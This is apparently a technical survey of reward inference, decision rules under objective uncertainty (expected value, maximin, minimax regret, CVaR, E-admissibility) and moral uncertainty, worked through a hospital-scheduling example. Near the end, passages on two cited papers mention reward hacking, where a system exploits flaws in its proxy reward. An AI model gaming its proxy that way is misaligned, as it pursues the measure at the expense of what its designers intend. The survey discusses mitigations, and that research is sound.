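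*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions. Observing behaviour in more environments does not remove this requirement. The paper uses the term "planner" for a function that takes a reward function and produces a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

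Suppose the scheduler always books cataract patients while heart patients wait. A sensible explanation might be that she cares more about the heart patients but puts off difficult cases. Three other explanations fit just as well:

- She has no preferences and follows a fixed habit.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward function pays 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else.
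- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward function pays −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, so a system that makes no assumptions about the planner has no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns under a reward function than the best policy for that function. By this theorem, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

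Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. A program that describes any pair fitting the behaviour can also compute the policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations above, so each is almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore cannot tell someone who pursues a goal competently from someone who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it wrong.

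The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation the shortest. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three odd ones is a conjecture. It is based partly on how much detail a full account of a person's biases would need, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what that person will pay for chocolate or for wine. The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying because a system with the reversed function would work against everything the person wants.

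Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions about which reward functions are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's preferences, which suggests they already share such assumptions. Every feasible set depends on an assumption of this kind. For example, the 14 functions left after Monday's booking are the right ones only if the scheduler was trying to choose well.

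### Measuring how well a reward function fits

Even with that assumption, estimating the feasible set can take too much data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove this with a small example that also applies to the hospital. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of day, and on each the scheduler chooses between a heart operation and a hip replacement. The engineers assume that the heart operation is worth the same amount θ, between −1 and 1, on every kind of day, and that the hip replacement is worth 0. If she always books the heart operation, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If she books the hip replacement on one kind of day and the heart operation on the rest, both choices can be optimal only if θ is 0. An observer who misses that one kind of day gets the wrong set, so the engineers have to observe all 1,000. Observing every state is practically impossible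 in a problem with millions of them.

Their solution is to replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how badly a reward function fits:

misfit(r) = best possible return under r − expert's return under r

The misfit of a reward function r is the regret the expert would have if r were the true reward function. The feasible set contains the functions with zero misfit. In the example, one exceptional kind of day gives θ = 1 a misfit of only 0.001, so failing to observe that kind of day hardly matters. In the paper's illustration, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A function that values the muffin at 0.99 and the cake at 1 has a misfit of 0.01, and one that values them at 0 and 1 has a misfit of 1. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right.

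No program can list infinitely many reward functions, so the algorithm tests one at a time. It estimates the expert's return from demonstrations and the best possible return from its own exploration of the environment. The second estimate minus the first is the function's estimated misfit, and the algorithm accepts the function if this is no greater than a threshold. Suppose the engineers want every function with a true misfit of at most 0.1, and the estimated misfit is accurate to within 0.02. A threshold of 0.12 then keeps all of those functions and accepts none with a true misfit above 0.14. Under a standard linear model of the environment, the amount of exploration required depends on the number of features that describe the environment, not on the number of states.

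The accepted functions form a neighbourhood around the feasible set, with distance measured by lost return. But this measure evaluates only the expert's behaviour. It gives a constant reward function a perfect score, and it cannot distinguish a function that ranks cake slightly above the muffin from one that ranks soup slightly above it. A low misfit shows that a function is consistent with the demonstrations but does not show that it would be good to optimise.

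### Learning from several imperfect people

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, and hospitals have more than one scheduler. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study what several demonstrators can show about a reward function when none of them follows the best policy. The engineers declare a limit on each demonstrator's regret. A reward function stays in the feasible set only if every demonstrator's regret under it is within that demonstrator's limit.

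Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which it is certain to shrink. They scale reward functions so that the rewards for all state–action pairs add up to 1. Suppose earlier demonstrators used 20 pairs between them, and a new one spends 30% of the time (with later steps discounted) on other pairs. One possible reward function assigns 1/20 to each of the 20 earlier pairs and zero to the rest. The earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one has a regret of 0.3/20, or 0.015. If the limit on the new demonstrator's regret is below 0.015, the new constraint removes this function from the set.

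Two guarantees describe how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would have produced. Both bound the largest regret of the optimal policy under any reward function still in the set. The first is useful when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally. The bound is then the difference between how that mixture and the optimal policy distribute their time, plus the limit on the mixture's regret.

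The second guarantee does not need anyone to be nearly optimal. It asks that the demonstrators' weaknesses expose every bad reward function. Call a function r̃ bad if the optimal policy π* has a regret above δ under it. For each bad function, there must be a demonstrator k with regret limit εₖ, and a reference function r′ under which π* is optimal, that meet two conditions. First, k's regret under r′ is within δ of the limit. Second, π* outperforms k by more under r̃ than under r′. Writing L for regret and U for return:

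L(πₖ, r̃) = L(π*, r̃) + [U(π*, r̃) − U(πₖ, r̃)]
> δ + [U(π*, r′) − U(πₖ, r′)]
= δ + L(πₖ, r′) ≥ εₖ

The bad function therefore violates k's limit and is excluded. The same is true of every bad function, so the optimal policy's regret is at most δ under every remaining function.

Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. They compared their method with a standard one that fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations together. The scores are the optimal policy's regret under the learned function, so lower is better.

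| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Standard | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Standard | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second pair of rows is more striking because the feasible set still recovers most of what the 20 people know between them, even though all of them are poor at the task. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators included, the learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

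The guarantees assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward functions, and the second guarantee also needs some limits to be nearly exact. Limits that are too strict can remove the intended objective, but if they are loosened too far they remove very little. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone cannot supply these limits. When nobody knows them, the paper recommends starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but says that better methods are needed.

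The other problem is the constant reward function, which can remain in the set even when both guarantees hold. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule to pick the function that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor. The knowledge that this policy is poor must also come from outside the demonstrations.

### A stated objective as evidence

A proxy is also evidence about the intended objective, because the designers chose it for a reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns this idea into a probability distribution. It assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind during development:

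P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp(β·V)

V is the expected score, under the true objective, of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment. β measures how reliably the designers choose good proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a credence for each possible true objective, given the proxy the designers wrote.

Suppose the hospital's designers could tell the program to put either heart operations or hip replacements first, and they choose heart operations. One hypothesis is that heart operations are worth 2 and hip replacements 1, and the other is the reverse. The program has one slot, always follows its instructions, and starts with equal credence in both hypotheses. If β is 1, the designers would choose "hearts first" with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%, under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. The program's credence in the first hypothesis therefore rises from 50% to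 73%.

Now suppose the training wards never received emergencies and the proxy gives them no points. No choice of proxy could have affected how the program handled emergencies during training, so the proxy contains no evidence about their value. The program's credences about emergencies stay where they started, and it can identify their value as unknown. A program that optimised the proxy directly would treat emergencies as worthless. This difference is the method's main advantage, since the aim is to avoid failures in situations that a system's designers did not consider.

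The method still relies on a model of the designers, including the value of β and the other proxies they could have written. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes clear that the true objective need not come from the same range of functions as the proxy, which matters because designers may be able to write only simple formulas for complicated goals. The system still needs a prior over the possible true objectives and a feasible way to update it.

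### Objectives that change

All these methods assume that the evidence concerns a single fixed objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind and describes how the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A plain set could list the same functions, but it would leave out the system's influence on which one the person has.

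In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. At first, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants it always to show them. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, which the paper calls normative ambiguity. If engineers treated both wishes as evidence about one fixed reward function, the only functions left would be those that rate the two policies as equally good, although Bob never holds that view.

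Better data about Bob would not settle which of his reward functions should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the system's influence seem desirable.

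## Rules for choosing an action when the objectives disagree

Evidence rarely narrows a family to one objective, and the best policy may differ between the objectives that remain. Unless optimising any one of them would be acceptable, the designers need a rule for choosing a policy based on its scores under all of them. Three well-known rules, based on the average score, the lowest score and the largest regret, give different answers for the hospital's four plans.

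| Plan | Average score | Lowest score | Regret on years | Regret on patients | Regret on priority | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 51.3 | 50 | 48 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 55.0 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 43.3 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

A plan's regret on an objective is the gap between its score and the best score among the four plans. Plan A has the best score on years, 100, and plan C scores 60, so C's regret on years is 40.

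### Averaging over the objectives

Expected value is the rule that Dewey's value learners follow, with p as the credence in each objective:

choose π to maximise p₁·U(π, r₁) + … + pₙ·U(π, rₙ)

With equal credences, plan A scores highest, at 63.3. The rule requires a credence for every objective and a common unit for the scores. It typically fails by giving up one objective entirely when the others gain enough, as plan A does with its zero on priority. The choice can also depend on small differences in credence that few boards could judge. If years and patients share the remaining credence equally, A is best when priority has less than about 41%, C between 41% and 48%, and D above 48%.

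As noted earlier, a value learner with nothing more to learn acts on a single averaged objective. The proof uses the fact that a return is a sum of rewards. The policy determines how likely the system is to reach each state, and these probabilities don't depend on which reward function is right. The rewards can therefore be averaged first and added up afterwards:

p₁·U(π, r₁) + … + pₙ·U(π, rₙ)
= E[ Σₜ γᵗ·(p₁·r₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + pₙ·rₙ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]
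= U(π, r̄)

Here r̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each state and action its average reward across the family. The first and last lines are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for infinite families too, if returns are bounded, and credits the original result to Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Minimising average regret also leads to the same policy, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because average regret is the average of the best possible returns minus the policy's average return, and only the second term depends on the policy.

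This also affects the program that infers its objective from a proxy and is left uncertain about the value of emergencies. If that value averages to zero under the program's credences, the program will ignore emergencies, just as it would if it optimised the proxy. Representing the uncertainty helps only if the program can learn more or uses a rule that isn't linear in the scores.

Learning helps because it rewards keeping options open. Suppose the board will decide which objective is right before the plan becomes final. The program could then use A for years or patients and D for priority, which averages 96.7. Keeping both plans available is worth up to 33 points, compared with committing to A now. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a system that learns the true reward function at some later time. If it has the same chance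 q of learning it at every step, its best behaviour until then maximises this reward:

R′(s) = (1 − q)·r̄(s) + q·(average, over the possible reward functions, of the best return from s)

It also discounts the future by (1 − q)γ instead of γ. The first term is the mean reward, and the second is the value of being well placed for whatever the objective turns out to be. Turner and colleagues compare this to a taxi driver with no passenger who waits close to many likely fares. The later the objective is expected to be revealed, the less the second term counts, and in the limit the system can do no better than maximise r̄.

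### Maximin and lotteries

The other way to make uncertainty count is a rule that isn't linear. Maximin judges each policy only by its worst score:

choose π to maximise the smallest of U(π, r₁), …, U(π, rₙ)

Plan B wins under maximin because it never scores below 50. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) presents the rule as a game against nature, in which nature tries to make the result as bad as possible. Maximin needs no credences, and its floor holds for every member of the family, which makes it attractive for proving guarantees. But it requires both the levels and the units of the scores to be comparable across the family. If every plan also included ten routine check-ups, each plan's patients score might rise by ten points. C would then score 55 on patients and still score 60 on years and priority, so its floor of 55 would beat B's 50, although the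 differences between the plans would be the same as before.

Maximin typically fails by being too cautious. If a fourth objective, savings on bed linen, gave plans A to D scores of 3, 1, 2 and 4 out of 100, their lowest scores across all objectives would be 0, 1, 2 and 4, and maximin would choose D because of linen. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They also warn that a self-driving car that considers only unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

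The hospital can get a higher floor than B's by using a lottery. Suppose it picks plan A with probability 9/19 and plan D with probability 10/19. The expected scores are:

- Years: (9·100 + 10·10)/19 = 52.6
- Patients: (9·90 + 10·20)/19 = 53.2
- Priority: (9·0 + 10·100)/19 = 52.6

This lottery has a higher expected score than B on all three objectives. The best possible lottery adds a small chance of C and raises the floor only to 52.9. But the guarantee covers only the expected score. After the draw, the hospital has either plan A, which scores zero on priority, or plan D, which scores 10 on years. A hospital that draws again every week will come close to the expected scores over a few years, so the lottery is an improvement for it, but a board that draws only once has good reason to prefer B.

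### Minimax regret

Minimax regret looks at the worst loss instead of the worst score. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, recommend it when a system knows which utility functions are possible but has no probabilities for them. In the notation used here:

choose π to minimise the largest, over all i, of [best return under rᵢ − U(π, rᵢ)]

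Plan C wins because it is never more than 45 points behind the best plan. The rule needs a common unit but not a common zero, since adding ten points to every plan's score on one objective leaves all the regrets unchanged. C also sensibly remains the choice despite the linen objective, because no plan scores above 4 on it and so no plan has a regret above 3 on it. Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that a policy is penalised under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that same function.

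The weakness is that adding an option that won't be chosen can change the choice between two others. Suppose the engineers add a plan E, which fills the week with minor procedures and scores 0 on years, 100 on patients and 0 on priority. Its largest regret is 100, so the board won't choose it. But E raises the best score on patients from 90 to 100, which raises C's regret there from 45 to 55. B's regret on patients rises only to 48, so its largest regret is still 50, and the board switches from C to B. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some control over the result. An AI system would compare each policy with every other policy it could follow, so learning a new skill might change its choice between two policies that don't use the skill.

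### Thresholds

A board may simply require every plan to be good enough:

keep every π with U(π, rᵢ) ≥ τᵢ for every i

Here τᵢ is the minimum acceptable score on objective i. The board needs to set one cut-off per objective, but it doesn't need credences or a common scale. If every cut-off is 50, only plan B passes. Plan C fails because it scores 45 on patients, even though it beats B by 8 points on years and 10 on priority. The rule does not account for how narrowly a plan misses a cut-off or how far it exceeds one.

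A threshold rule may also leave several plans or none. A cut-off of 45 keeps both B and C, and a cut-off of 51 rejects all four plans. Raising a common cut-off until only one plan survives is equivalent to applying maximin. Thresholds make most sense when the numbers have an independent meaning, such as a legal limit on waiting times. Otherwise, the decision depends on whoever sets the cut-off.

### Between the average and the worst case

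Conditional value at risk is the average score over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5%, and the user chooses how large that part is. If credences are equal and the user chooses the worst third, each plan's value is its lowest score, so the board chooses B. With the worst two thirds, each plan's value is the average of its two lowest scores, and C wins with 52.5 against 51 for B, 45 for A and 15 for D. With the whole distribution, the rule becomes expected value and A wins.

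Brown and colleagues combine this measure with the ordinary average:

choose π to maximise λ·(average return) + (1 − λ)·(average return in the worst part)

λ runs from 0, which considers only the worst part, to 1, which considers only the average. If the worst part is the worst third, the hospital chooses B for λ below about 0.58, C up to about 0.84, and A above that. The rule needs credences, a common scale, and two settings that somebody has to justify.

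Value at risk, an alternative measure, is the score at the edge of the worst part. It doesn't reflect how bad scores get beyond that edge, and finding the policy that maximises it is computationally hard. Conditional value at risk avoids both problems. For a finite sample of reward functions, Brown and colleagues turn their rule into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In their tests, solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

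Brown and colleagues tested policies for a factory whose machines pass through four stages of wear. At each stage, the operator can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous, with the risk growing as the machine ages. Nobody knows the exact costs, so they drew 2,000 possible reward functions and treated the worst 1% as the worst cases. The policy that maximised the average return never replaced anything. The most cautious policy replaced parts with some probability in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Policies in between gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

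In a second experiment, the system had to cross a grid after seeing one demonstration that didn't show how large the penalty was for some of the squares. For suitable values of λ, a version of the rule that measured returns against the demonstrator's did better than an existing maximin method, both on average and in the worst 5% of cases. It also beat a method that ignored risk.

These results depend on the part of the distribution that evidence supports least. The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, and the prior largely determines their number and severity. Brown and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty the system represents. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later extended the approach to problems with continuous states and actions, where a linear program over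 every state is impossible.

### Rules that may leave several plans

All the rules so far, except thresholds, select a single plan unless there is a tie. Two rules from the theory of imprecise probabilities only remove clearly unsuitable plans. This theory replaces a single set of credences with a range of them. If the board has no idea what credences to use, the range includes every possible weighting of the three objectives.

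- Maximality keeps a plan if, for each other plan, there is a weighting under which it does at least as well as that plan.
- E-admissibility keeps a plan if there is one weighting under which it does at least as well as all the other plans.

Maximality lets the weighting change from one comparison to the next. No plan in the table beats another on all three objectives, so maximality keeps all four. E-admissibility keeps A and D, which are best when all the weight is on years or on priority. It also keeps C, which scores 60 with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, compared with 55 for D, 51 for B and 50 for A. It drops B because no set of weights ranks it first.

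Neither rule needs credences, and neither needs a common scale if all weightings are allowed. The drawback is that they can leave the board undecided between several actions. Maximality also keeps B, even though the board can be sure that B is never the best choice. If the board accepts lotteries, maximality drops B as well, because the lottery between A and D beats B on every objective.

If the family contains only the three original objectives, C is never the best and E-admissibility rules it out. Adding mixtures of those objectives makes C admissible again, but the engineers can't tell from the board's comparisons between plans whether the mixtures belong in the family. They need to know whether the board thinks one of the three objectives is right or thinks some balance between them could be.

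*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) notes that every E-admissible option is maximal, and that every maximal option passes a cruder test called interval dominance. This test removes an option only if its best expected score is below another option's worst expected score. It can serve as a first filter when there are many options, but it removes none of the hospital's plans, because each scores above 50 on at least one objective. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over maximin in problems with a sequence of decisions.

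When the rule permits several plans, a system may pick any of them. It should then usually stick with that plan, because separate arbitrary picks can add up to a loss, as they did for the hospital's two wards. It can also apply a second rule to the remaining plans. The order of the rules matters, because maximin gives B when applied to all four plans but C when applied to the three that are E-admissible. If the objectives belong to different people, those people can vote or bargain.

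The system can also gather evidence that distinguishes between the remaining candidates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set much like the E-admissible one, made up of the policies that could still be optimal given what the system knows about the reward function. The method collects behaviour from two policies, a trusted reference policy and the one that is best under the current repaired reward function. If both could still be optimal, and comparing them is informative enough, total regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

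### Using regret to choose questions

Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret both to choose a policy and to decide what to ask the user. Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. For each policy the system could choose, an imaginary adversary picks a rival policy and a reward function within the bounds to make the system's loss relative to the rival as large as possible. The system chooses the policy for which this largest loss is smallest. If that loss is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any reward function within the bounds.

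The adversary can choose from infinitely many reward functions, so the algorithm starts with a short list of them. It finds the best policy against the functions on the list, then looks for another that hurts this policy more than any of them. If there is one, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats. Otherwise, it has found the answer. Finding the worst function is slow because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. An approximation made this step much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

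Each question to the user has the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the range. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest range. The second multiplies each range by how often the chooser's or the adversary's policy takes the corresponding action, and picks the reward with the largest product.

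Suppose a cataract operation is worth between 0 and 10 points and a hip replacement between 3 and 7. Both policies perform two hip replacements a day but only one cataract operation every ten days. Under the first method, the AI asks about cataract operations because their range is wider, at 10 points rather than 4. Under the second, it multiplies each range by the number of operations per day, which gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 for cataract operations and 4 × 2 = 8 for hip replacements, so it asks whether a hip replacement is worth at least 5 points. That answer is much more likely to affect which policy is best.

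In 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove it. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained at the end, when the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under the first method.

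Regan and Boutilier also tested the method on a system that divides computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action combinations. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When the system chose its policies by maximin but picked questions the same way, its questions covered about 68%. In the random problems, the regret-based system even achieved better worst-case scores than the maximin systems after the first few questions, because its questions were more useful.

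The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly, but real people sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticise elicitation methods based on minimax regret because they cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. A system that keeps credences can recover from a wrong answer, because the answer only shifts them. But if it recommends whatever has the highest expected utility, it is again optimising a single mean objective between questions.

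### Computing the rules for larger problems

Minimax regret can be hard to compute even when the list of possibilities is short. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of environments that may differ in their rewards and in what the actions lead to. They prove that minimizing the maximum regret with a single policy that uses no randomness or memory is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

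The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. Each state stands for a statement, the policy's action in that state makes the statement true or false, and each environment checks one of the puzzle's conditions. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when it solves the puzzle. The environments differ in where actions lead, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is equally hard when only the objective is uncertain. For a short list of reward functions in one known environment, with randomised policies allowed, a linear program can find the minimax-regret policy using one linear constraint per reward function.

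Lutz and colleagues also developed an exact algorithm, KAPS. It fixes the policy's actions one at a time and abandons a partial policy as soon as even its best completion would have more regret than a policy already found. With five minutes per problem, it proved its answer optimal for 9 of 13 test problems, while an earlier exact method did so for 3. On a taxi problem with 501 states and six possible environments, its policy had a worst-case regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best policy from any other method and 35.4 for the policy that was optimal for the average of the environments.

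The algorithm is mainly for preparing several policies in advance and picking one when the true environment becomes known. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret in every benchmark and eliminated regret in two. The hospital's table has the same pattern. If the board can prepare two plans and will learn the right objective before the schedule starts, preparing both A and D reduces the largest regret from 45 to 0.

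Problems with a few hundred states are still tiny compared with those a language model faces, so methods for language models use approximations. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a set of reward models that are consistent with people's stated preferences. In each round, it trains the language model to improve on the previous round's version under the least favourable reward model in the set:

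choose π to maximise the smallest, over r in the set, of [U(π, r) − U(previous π, r)]

Staying with the previous policy scores zero, so if training finds the best policy, that policy will do no worse than the previous one under any reward model in the set. The drawback is a bias towards the starting point. Under this rule, the hospital would keep whichever of the four plans it already used, because each of the others is worse on at least one objective.

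For reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its proxy reward, minimax regret is still mainly a proposal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests it for when designers don't know how closely their proxy correlates with the true reward. The policy would minimise its largest regret over all plausible levels of correlation. The paper gives an exact formula for the worst case at any one level. The main obstacle is estimating, during training, how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.

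## Uncertainty between moral theories and disagreement between people

Most rules for choosing between objectives assume that each objective gives every plan a numerical score, and several also assume that the scores share a unit. Engineers can often arrange this for candidate reward functions, because they decide what form the functions take. They have less control over moral theories, which philosophers developed for other purposes. Suppose the hospital's three objectives are rival theories of what a hospital ought to do. The board gives a credence of 0.2 to adding years of life, 0.35 to treating as many patients as possible, and 0.45 to prioritizing the worst off. The board has to know what each theory's scores mean before it can use these credences.

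### What moral theories can measure and compare

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) classify theories by how much information they give about choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory favours an option.

| Kind of theory | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preorder | A ranking with some pairs left unranked | Neither A nor D ranks above the other |
| Ordinal scale | A full ranking, but no distances | D is best, then C, B and A |
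| Interval scale | The relative sizes of differences | D's lead over C is four times C's lead over B |
| Ratio scale | A meaningful zero as well | C does six times as much good as D |

Some theories also forbid an option instead of giving it a low score. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% in a rule against ever eating pork. Nothing in the rule implies that enough pleasant meals would make up for breaking it, so it's unclear what score the pie should get.

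Even moral theories that each measure value on a numerical scale may have no common unit. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) compares two forms of utilitarianism, one that maximises total well-being and one that maximises the average. If each person in a city of a million gains one unit of well-being, the total rises by a million and the average by one. Treating a unit of total well-being as equal in importance to a unit of average well-being would give the average theory almost no influence, and Gustafsson thinks any other exchange rate would be arbitrary too.

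A board could avoid all this if it were nearly certain of one theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it rarely should be, because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies used questions whose answers researchers could check, so they support the claim about ethics only by analogy.

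### Whether moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do

Some philosophers deny that the board needs any rule for moral uncertainty. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) attributes this position to Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, among others. On this view, what people ought to do may depend on their uncertainty about facts, but not on their uncertainty about morality. If priority to the worst off is the true theory, a board that chooses plan A acts wrongly, however carefully it weighed its credences.

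One argument for this view is that a good person cares about patients, not about doing whatever turns out to be right. Another is that the proposed rules lead to a regress. A board that is unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct, and it would then need another rule to choose among those rules.

Defenders reply that "should" has two senses. Packing a raincoat on a day that stays dry is the wrong choice in one sense, but a reasonable one if the forecast was for rain. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that there is a similar sense of "ought" that depends on a person's moral credences. Harman and Weatherson could still be right about which acts are truly wrong, but engineers cannot program a system to follow the true theory when nobody knows which theory is true, so they need some procedure either way. The regress does show that choosing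 the procedure is itself a contestable moral judgment.

### Expected choiceworthiness

With the board's credences, four simple rules select three different plans.

| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | Priority has the highest credence, 0.45 | D |
| Choose the option most likely to be best | A 0.55, D 0.45 | A |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | C 54.75, D 54, A 51.5, B 51.1 | C |
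| Weighted pairwise majority | A beats every other plan by 0.55 to 0.45 | A |

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the board has definite credences and the theories provide comparable interval scales. This is the expected value rule with moral theories in place of candidate rewards. *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends the idea that a theory's probability and the size of the differences in choiceworthiness it assigns between options should both count.

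Kira's dinner shows why it matters how much is at stake under each theory. The pie is best under the theory she finds most likely. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably have the highest expected choiceworthiness. She would lose a little pleasure by choosing the curry if only human welfare matters, whereas each other dish would be seriously wrong under some theory she finds plausible.

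The main difficulty is comparing scores across theories. As with the simple average, changing one theory's unit can change the winner. If the engineers multiply every score for years of life by ten, the expected scores become 231.5 for A, 162.75 for C, 144.7 for B and 72 for D, so the board switches from C to A. An interval scale has no natural unit, so nothing in the theory makes the original numbers more correct than the new ones.

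One reply is to put all the theories on an equal footing before averaging. The board could rescale each theory so that its best available plan scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Multiplying by ten then makes no difference, and the expected scores are:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

A also wins if the board instead equalises the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Newberry and Ord report that a study of these methods found equalising variance the most promising.

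However, rescaling makes the choice depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone suggests closing the theatres for the week, which would score 0 on everything. Closing them is no better than A under any theory and worse under two, so the suggestion shouldn't affect the choice. But it lowers the worst score for years from 10 to 0 and for patients from 20 to 0, which changes the scaling. C now scores 0.565 and A still scores 0.55, so C wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options that no other option dominates. That would exclude the closure and make A win again, although adding a serious new plan could still change the choice.

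Fanaticism is another problem, because a theory that someone gives almost no credence can dominate their decision if the stakes are large enough under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, so even a tiny chance that they suffer leads her to spend nearly all her time and money helping them. Equalising the theories' scales limits this effect.

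Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a mistake. Newberry and Ord add that avoiding it creates other problems. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in how it ranks options across different choices.

### Following the likeliest theory

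My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the most likely theory, avoids comparisons between theories. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that it gives consistent choices over time. They said that its main rivals either lead to moral versions of the money pump or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

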